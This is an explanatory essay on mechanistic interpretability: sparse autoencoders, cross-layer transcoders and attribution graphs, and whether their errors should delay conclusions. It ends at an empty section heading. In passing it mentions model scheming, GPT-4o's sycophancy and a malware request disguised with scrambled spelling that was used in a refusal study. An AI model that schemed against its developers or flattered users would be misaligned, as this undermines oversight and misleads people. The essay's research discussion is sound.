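# Should conclusions about language model internals wait for better interpretability tools?

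## How sparse dictionaries and replacement models describe a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, based on the numbers they compute between input and output. A language model learns its abilities in training instead of following a program someone wrote, so even its developers cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore built tools that try to break a model's internal state into parts a person can name. In early 2025, the most popular of these tools that needed no labelled examples were sparse dictionaries, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have since used a relative of these dictionaries to build "replacement models", which are copies of a model with some of the original components replaced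 by more readable ones.

Researchers disagree about whether sparse dictionaries and replacement models are good enough yet to support conclusions about how language models work. Critics say that these tools miss some of the model's computation and introduce patterns of their own. Defenders answer that the tools, though imperfect, have already produced findings that hold up when tested. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how the tools work.

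### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within each position using units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. The model uses the final state of that list to predict the next token.

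An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model in which each residual stream activation has 512 numbers. One can picture such an activation as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It may have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have memorised a similar sentence. Both would produce the same answer, but if the model used Texas as an intermediate step, the activations between the question and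 the answer should contain some trace of it.

A neuron in a large language model is usually polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated things, so its activity alone does not reveal which of them is present. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

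The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model itself represents and uses; "this is about Texas" might be one. The definition is not settled, and Elhage and colleagues considered three, worked with one of them, and warned against committing to any too early. The hypothesis assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so that an activation is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A model can use these to store the extra features, though a readout of one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that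 each is absent most of the time.

In the smallest case, two features share one number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the example *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A positive *h* means the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means the second is. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, is enough to read both. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and *h* is zero. If each feature occurs independently in one of every hundred inputs, both are present in one of every ten thousand.

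Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead to such arrangements. They trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on made-up data, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues note that if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and sparse dictionaries take it as their starting point.

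### The sparse autoencoder

If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, then a large enough collection of activations might allow one to recover the list. A sparse dictionary is an attempt at this: a learned set of directions, only a few of which go into rebuilding any one activation. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with an encoder and a decoder. Each unit between the two is a latent. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of coefficients, one for each latent:

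**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**)

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions **f**, each multiplied by its coefficient:

**x̂** = *c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + … + *c*ₙ**f**ₙ

There are more latents than numbers in the activation, often many times more. Training adjusts the matrix *M* and the vector **b**. The directions **f** are the rows of *M* in this version, while other SAEs learn separate directions for the decoder. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, has two terms:

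*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + … + |*c*ₙ|)

The first term is the square of the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every coefficient above zero. A latent therefore stays off unless using it reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty.

Suppose an activation of length *s* points exactly along one latent's unit-length direction, and the SAE gives that latent the value *c*. The loss is then (*s* − *c*)² + α*c*, which is smallest at *c* = *s* − α/2. The SAE therefore rebuilds the activation slightly too short, even with the perfect direction in its dictionary, and if *s* is below α/2 it leaves the latent off. A larger α gives a shorter description but a less accurate copy, and Cunningham and colleagues saw this loss of accuracy in their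 own dictionaries. At α = 0 the copy can be better, but nothing keeps the description short. In their tests, a dictionary trained that way lost its advantage in tracing a behaviour to a few latents. The researcher has to choose α, and minimising the loss doesn't determine the right value.

The loss also has no term for whether the latents match the model's features, and training never has access to those features. Cunningham and colleagues used separate symbols for the network's unknown features and the dictionary's directions, and hoped that each feature would have a close match among the directions. A low loss means that the dictionary rebuilds activations accurately from few latents, but it doesn't show whether a given latent corresponds to a feature.

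Papers do not always keep this distinction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the units of their dictionaries "features" because they think the word better captures the units' role in the computation. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because people use "feature" for several different things. Strictly, the "Texas feature" in Anthropic's papers is a latent that researchers have labeled "Texas".

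People can write such labels by reading passages on which the latent is active. A language model can also write the label, then use it to predict how strongly the latent activates on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the one labelled as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, labelled as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so its label was of no use for prediction.

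### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how the next MLP turns that state into a new one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains the difficulty with the example of a latent before an MLP that is active on Polish surnames and helps activate a latent after it. An experiment on one input can establish the connection for that input, but on another input the first latent might be active and the second not.

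A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates what the MLP does. It takes the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output, *y*, by way of sparse latents with strengths *z*:

*L* = ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₙ|)

The transcoder loss has the same form as the SAE loss but a different target. The advantage is that a latent in one layer has a fixed connection to a latent in a later layer, which researchers can compute from the direction the first latent writes and the direction the second reads. These dictionaries are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 latents each, trained with the language model's weights frozen.

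Ameisen and colleagues went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over latents from all layers up to ℓ:

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *W*(1→ℓ)*a*(1) + *W*(2→ℓ)*a*(2) + … + *W*(ℓ→ℓ)*a*(ℓ)

Here *a*(1) is the list of latent strengths at layer 1, and *W*(1→ℓ) holds the directions that those latents write at layer ℓ. Training again minimises squared error plus a sparsity penalty, both summed over the layers. The CLT is meant to shorten explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them into latents at layer 1. The result is easier to read, but if the original model does pass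 through those steps, the CLT has hidden them. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLPs' outputs with the CLT's outputs gives a replacement model. Without correction, it diverges from the original model because an error at one layer carries into the next layer's input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a corrected copy for each prompt they studied, called the local replacement model.

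They began by running the original model on the prompt and recording its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token position from each earlier one. In the copy, they froze these patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations, so that the direct effects of latents on one another add up. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the copy can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why attention moved it.

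Next they added back, at every layer and token, the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's version. The copy then reproduces the original's output exactly, because the correction supplies whatever the latents missed. A badly trained CLT would also match after this correction, so the match is not evidence that the latents capture the computation.

Researchers can draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which represent the corrections. Error nodes influence other nodes, but they have no inputs in the graph and nobody can interpret them. The value of the edge from latent *s* to latent *t* is the activation strength of *s* multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The values of the edges into a latent add up to its total input, which must pass a threshold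 for the latent to be active.

Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges, rescales them so that those entering each node sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix *A*. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. By default, the program keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The thresholds were chosen by hand, and the paper describes them as arbitrary.

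Hundreds of nodes can remain, many of them near-duplicates. Researchers group these into "supernodes" by hand. In another of the team's examples, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the prompt, so the researchers grouped the three together. Automated grouping did not work well enough to replace this step, so the simple diagrams in the published papers depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

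For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram has a "Dallas" group that activates a "Texas" group. A "capital" group activates a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes capitals as the next word. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". The diagram also has a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route, so the model seems to use both routes rather than just one.

So far, the diagram describes the copy. To test it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues set the latents in one group at a time to a negative multiple of their original strength and measured what changed. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that was not a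 capital.

Swapping Texas for California is a more informative test. The researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a "California" group of latents in the corresponding position. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. The result is good evidence that the model can reach its answer through an intermediate step for the state. It is weaker evidence about individual latents, because the researchers changed whole groups at once.

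### Probes, directions and interventions

Other methods start from a concept the researcher has already chosen and don't need a sparse dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, such as those from sentences about Texas and those from sentences about other states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and uses that sum to predict the label. An accurate probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read this way even in untrained networks with random weights.

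A difference-in-means direction is even simpler. It is the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a contrasting set. Computing it requires no training, but it cannot detect a property that leaves both averages the same.

Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs to see how its behaviour changes. The direction can come from a latent, a probe or a difference of means, and the researcher chooses how strongly to add it. Switching on the California latents was an example of steering.

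Ablation removes a direction from the activations or sets a latent to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, that is evidence that the model used what the researcher removed. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active only on apostrophes, the prediction of the letter "s", which usually follows the apostrophe in words such as "let's", fell most.

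## The objection and its premises

The case for waiting starts from two faults that the tools' builders admit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts. It also says that some of the mechanisms the method shows may be artifacts, which come from the tool or the data rather than from the model's computation. Anthropic still claims "solid evidence" for several findings, including that Claude picks a rhyming word before it writes the line leading up to it.

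Someone who thinks that the faults rule out such findings could argue as follows:

1. The tools leave much of the model's computation unexplained.
2. Part of what they show is artifact.
3. Researchers have warrant for a claim about mechanism only if neither fault could overturn it.
4. Researchers can build better tools in time.
5. So conclusions should wait.

None of the critics discussed below states all five steps as a single argument. Most hold one or two of the premises, and some reject another.

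### What could overturn a claim

Few people dispute that the tools miss a lot and produce artifacts. Sharkey and colleagues list high reconstruction error among the main limitations of sparse dictionaries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can likewise yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the same problem for automatic interpretability scores.

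But neither fault shows that any particular finding is wrong. A tool can miss nine-tenths of what a model does and still describe the remaining tenth accurately. The argument relies on premise 3 to get from faulty tools to doubtful findings, and whether that step works depends largely on what "could" means in the premise.

Taken strictly, the premise requires us to reject a claim if any undiscovered computation might conceivably contradict it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues that the field should aim to understand neural networks fully. One commenter replied that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires arguing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and that a person cannot hold that much detail in mind. By this standard, nobody could ever justify a claim about a large model. Waiting would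 be pointless, because better tools would not help unless they were perfect.

On a more moderate reading, a claim fails only if someone can name a way for it to be false that fits all the evidence so far. Critics mostly ask for something like this. *The Dead Salmons* calls on researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative explanations and to quantify their uncertainty. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for identification assumptions, under which the evidence would support one causal explanation over its rivals. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Papers often reported a good score on a validation metric instead, but Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification". For example, the local replacement model's output would match the original model's even with a badly trained transcoder.

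Lin and Liu want authors to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They do not ask anyone to wait for better interpretability tools.

Authors can also make weaker claims. A pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the strength of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. Authors who claim that a model uses some information, but whose only evidence is a probe, can either run another experiment or weaken the claim.

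### A true finding from a faulty instrument

Suppose two researchers have the same attribution graph for the Dallas prompt. One immediately reports that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The other reports this only after trying the California swap and seeing the model answer "Sacramento". Years later, a much better tool confirms the claim, but also shows that the graph missed most of the model's routes to the answer and lumped together latents with different functions.

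The first researcher was right by luck, because a Texas step that the model never takes would have looked the same in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues warn that when a graph shows one latent affecting another through several steps, that effect may not exist in the original model.

The second researcher relied on the same faulty graph to decide what to change. But her evidence is the answer "Sacramento", which came from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important check, partly because some of the internal effects they measure agree with the graph by construction. For her to be wrong, a change chosen using a faulty graph would have to produce, by accident, the capital of the same state she swapped in.

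There is still one specific and reasonable doubt about her claim. The California latents might represent the word "Sacramento" directly, rather than the state. She can test this with the tools she already has, by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for some other fact about the state.

If premise 3 is a standard for claims, it rules out only the first announcement. If it is a standard for instruments, it also rules out the second, and the second researcher has to withhold a true claim for which she had good grounds.

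A sound tool can also lead to a false finding. A commenter on the post *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* describes studying a small transformer by reading some of its weights directly, without using a dictionary. The weights seemed to show that the model had learned to match parentheses, but a few test sentences showed that it was attending to the latest bracket and not tracking how deeply the brackets were nested. The commenter suggests asking whether a specific claim is testable instead of whether the tool is trustworthy, but concedes that this may not work for the hardest questions, such as whether a model is scheming (hiding its real aims from its developers). If a claim can't be tested, people have little to go on except the quality of the tool.

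### Three meanings of waiting

Waiting can mean at least three things. It can mean suspending judgment on a claim until the evidence improves. It can mean not publishing a result, or not using it in decisions such as whether to release a model. It can also mean shifting research effort from applying the current tools to building better ones.

Withholding belief does not depend on premise 4, because one should not believe a claim when the evidence for it is too weak, whether or not better tools are coming. Moving research effort does depend on premise 4, but it does not require doubting existing findings. Someone who believed every published result might still think that researchers could learn little more with the current tools.

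Researchers can also publish a claim before they believe it, provided that readers know it is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues describe their attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses about the model, and publishing such hypotheses lets other people test them too. Problems arise when the public hears the claims without the caveats.

According to the post on uninterpretable interpretability, that happened with natural language autoencoders, a newer Anthropic tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic found that the descriptions included made-up information between 35% and 75% of the time, and its technical write-up recommended the tool for generating hypotheses. Its official video mentioned no limitations, and some people online concluded that researchers could now verify whether a model was scheming. The post objects to how Anthropic presented the work, not to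 its publication. *EIS XIII* (2024) made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier results with sparse autoencoders, calling them useful for science but oversold in the name of safety.

Whether a result is reliable enough to use depends on the purpose. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because their methods could easily have missed a problem. A graph that shows a suspicious step is more useful, since it gives researchers something to investigate even if they don't yet trust the graph. Some uses require no belief about mechanism. For example, an engineer can use a steering direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour without deciding whether the model uses that direction as a feature.

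### Build, apply or give up

The sharpest disagreement is about where research effort should go. Gao wants more effort put into rigorous methods. He argues that full understanding would help to separate hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming, and would be more likely to carry over to future systems that work differently.

He would measure progress by replacing parts of a model's computation and checking its performance. To test explanations of features, researchers would write down when each feature should be active, simulate activations from those descriptions, and substitute them for the real ones. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. To test a circuit, they would replace the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and again look for a drop in performance. Every existing technique scores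 exactly zero on the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can come up with, so researchers use weaker ones.

Gao sees progress as passing stricter and stricter tests, but he does not conclude that researchers should withhold findings until the score rises. He wants the field to reward rigour more, because a stricter test tends to make a paper's results look less impressive. He is hopeful but not certain that the tools can be good enough, and allows that full understanding might not be possible. One supporter in the comments thinks an approach should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

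In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda argued that the plan to reverse-engineer language models completely had done too little for the field's near-term goals, and that it was time for "pragmatic" interpretability. Christopher Potts of Stanford University summarises the argument in his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song he wrote about the field in 2026. The team now prefers to judge its work by tasks with checkable results and to try simple methods first, partly because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon.

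Potts replies that the team gave the ambitious plan only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400. He agrees that smaller wins make more sense if the aim is safety. If his longer estimates are right, Gao's programme may still be worth pursuing, but people making decisions about current models can't wait for it to finish.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six research orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to use current methods more and to develop better ones. They criticise researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and they call for more validation. Lindsey and colleagues also want both. They call their method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best way to understand models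 in the long run, but they keep using them while better methods are in development.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject premise 4. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a mechanistic explanation of a large model may be unattainable because people want it to be both detailed and short. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model should also be compressible to a far smaller size. Any summary that short would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

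Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the components they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend assuming that mechanistic interpretability will not work out, spending less on it, and instead studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

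The argument from size is strong against a complete explanation, but not against narrow claims. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reach "Austin" by way of Texas is short because it describes one step on one prompt rather than the whole model. The BERT case is a better argument against narrow claims, since the error concerned the role of a single neuron. But researchers exposed that error with a second dataset and did not need a better tool. The comparison with meteorology supports drawing some conclusions from incomplete knowledge.

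Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, warns against dismissing whole areas of research and prefers to assess each claim separately. He thinks the sceptics' case is strongest on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits helped to fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, while investing in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. He would therefore wait to use interpretability tools for judging risk, but would not delay research or publication.

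Even if better tools arrive in time, they may have faults too. In his notes to the song, Potts acknowledges that causal methods, including one he helped develop, can also find structure in random networks. Natural language autoencoders can express much more than a probe, but they can also add information to their descriptions that was never in the activation. Anyone who proposes waiting therefore has to specify which fault the next tool should fix and which claims depend on it.

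## How much the tools leave unexplained, and when it matters

The argument for waiting starts from the premise that current tools leave much of a model's computation unexplained. The unexplained share can be about a tenth or more than half, depending on how it is measured. Agreeing on a figure would not settle whether a given finding is reliable, because even a small unexplained share can include what a behaviour depends on, and a large one may not.

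### Errors in the activations

Explained variance measures how closely a tool copies activations. It compares the squared reconstruction error, added up over many activations, with the squared distance of those activations from their average **m**:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / Σ‖**x** − **m**‖²

A perfect copy scores 1, and a tool that always returns the average activation scores 0. Ameisen and colleagues instead report the normalised error averaged over layers, which was 21.7% for their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and an error of about 11.5%.

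Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 1), and a tool reconstructs it as (3, 0). The squared length of the activation is 3² + 1² = 10 and the squared error is 1, so the tool has explained 90% of the squared length. (This percentage equals the explained variance if the average activation is zero.) Now suppose the model refuses a request only when the second number is above zero. If the reconstruction replaced the activation, the model would never refuse.

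If refusal depended only on the first number, the same copy would preserve it perfectly, and so would a much worse one. For example, if the activation is (1, 3) and the tool returns (1, 0), the copy explains only 10% of the squared length, but any behaviour that depends only on the first number is unchanged. Explained variance gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, but later layers may depend on something that varies less.

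Researchers therefore also measure how much the error harms the model's predictions. The usual yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They compute this loss with the original activation, with the SAE's copy in its place, and with the activation ablated:

loss recovered = (*L*(ablated) − *L*(copy)) / (*L*(ablated) − *L*(original))

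A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the copy as with the original activation, and a score of 0 means the copy is no better than ablation. Ablating a whole activation can ruin the model's predictions, which makes a high score easy to get. If the loss is 3 with the original, 13 with ablation and 4 with the copy, the score is 0.9. But a rise in loss from 3 to 4 means the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

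Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose the copy adds 5 to the loss on one token in every thousand and nothing to the rest. The average loss rises by 0.005, so with the same original and ablation losses, the score is 99.95%. If those are the tokens where the model starts to refuse or comply, the score is useless as a guide to refusals.

### Agreement between the copy and the model

A stricter test replaces every MLP at once and checks whether the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give this figure only for that research model, though people sometimes repeat it as if it applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose fairly hard prompts, where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier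 text would presumably be higher.

An error in any layer can spoil the final prediction, so the test can be failed even when most of the steps were right. The two models can also pass it by reaching the same word through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would show up only on unusual inputs.

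Attribution graphs have two scores based on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and latents rather than from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

The difference matters most for long chains. In a chain with three links, suppose every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input has a known source. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the explanation loses a fifth of what remains at every link.

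One of the published examples is the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT's graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph built with ordinary transcoders scores lower, at 0.78 and 0.37, probably because its chains are longer. These scores are for this prompt only.

Pruning lowers the scores further because the nodes it removes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes, and the score fell to 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the small diagrams they draw by hand from these graphs, since the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as latents that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

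### What the error contains

The part of the signal that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses could be something a better dictionary would find, or something no sparse dictionary can capture. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible causes of SAE error. Researchers may be bad at training SAEs, or may allow too few latents to be active at once. Part of the signal may be dense, meaning it is present most of the time, and so not suit a sparse description. Or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong.

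Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate such causes by studying the error itself. Using SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how much of the error vector they could predict by multiplying the original activation by a fixed matrix. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs.

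A missing direction would produce this kind of predictable error. In the two-number example, the error (0, 1) is the activation's second number, so a matrix can reproduce it exactly. A dictionary with one more latent could also learn it. The predictable half may therefore contain features the SAE has not yet learned.

The unpredictable half, by contrast, stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents did not change. In some other layers it shrank somewhat. Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each half. The SAE trained on the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic test of interpretability. A slower but more accurate way of choosing the latents' strengths reduced the total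 error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

These differences are modest, but they suggest that the unpredictable half contains fewer undiscovered features, and that larger dictionaries alone may not remove it. It still can't be ignored, because when Engels and colleagues added either half of the error back to the SAE's copy, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that half's size.

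Another result from 2024 seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with an SAE's copy damaged the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. He called the errors "pathological". If he was right, explained variance would greatly understate the harm, since it treats all errors of the same size alike.

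The comparison depends on the baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a more realistic one, the difference between two of the model's own activations instead of a random direction, and the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. GPT-2 reacts more strongly to changes towards activations it actually produces than to changes in random directions, so Gurnee's baseline was too mild. The errors are still harmful, but their effect is unsurprising for changes of that size.

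Even an accurate list of active latents may not capture everything that matters about which latents occur together and how strongly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents. Real GPT-2 activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. The artificial ones did not, even when they matched the statistics and geometry of the latents in real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the model's activations are not simply "bags of SAE latents".

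### What a lower error means

The Google DeepMind team that turned to pragmatic interpretability has asked what it means when a tool's error falls but does not reach zero. A lower error would be clear progress if it always brought the latents closer to the model's features and made the copy work more like the model, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs had smaller errors and scored better on two automatic measures of interpretability, but their latents were narrower. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" latent should be. They found none, and each latent covered fewer contexts in larger CLTs. A larger dictionary may thus describe the activations better while splitting the concept a researcher cares about into many latents.

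Larger CLTs were also no better at predicting how the original model responds to interventions. If anything, the largest were slightly worse. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of changing a latent therefore can't assume that the dictionary with the lowest error will predict it best.

Two dictionaries can also have equally low errors but contain different directions. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares SAEs that start from different random numbers but train on the same small transformer, which does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their agreement rose for more than 1,000 further passes. Stopping training when the error levelled off would have produced a dictionary that gave accurate reconstructions but whose directions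 depended largely on the random starting numbers.

Zhang, Wang and Wang reach a related conclusion mathematically. If activations are mixtures of sparse features, a standard SAE generally fails to recover those features unless they are extremely sparse. Some features come out too weak and others vanish. A lower error is therefore useful evidence about the SAE's copy of the activations, but a claim about a particular latent needs separate evidence.

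### What the graphs do not show

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" is their own judgment. The published cases are therefore a selected sample, as they acknowledge. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, not as evidence of how common those mechanisms are. The one-quarter figure is also not an accuracy rate, so it does not imply that three-quarters of the published findings are wrong.

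Some failures are easy to see in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The text was unlike most of the CLT's training data, which may explain why the CLT copied the activations so poorly.

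Failures that involve attention are harder to notice. The local replacement model freezes attention patterns, so the graph has no node for where the model attends, not even an error node.

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the model had latents for the idea of an antonym, for smallness and for the language of the prompt. The antonym latents seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend. In their March 2025 paper, the researchers called this step "invisible to our current approach" and drew it as a dotted line.

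The researchers had other evidence that the antonym latents matter. When they suppressed these latents and switched on synonym latents from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. This worked only when they set the synonym latents to an unnatural strength, six times their normal activation. The experiment supports the claim that the latents control which operation the model performs, but the account of how they do it is less certain.

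A multiple-choice question shows how much a graph can miss in this way. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found latents that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They say that in many cases their graphs were "essentially useless" because they left out attention steps.

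Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, although a model's answer may depend on one latent suppressing another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find these latents, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left out the latents whose suppression allowed the model to answer.

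### When the missing part changes the conclusion

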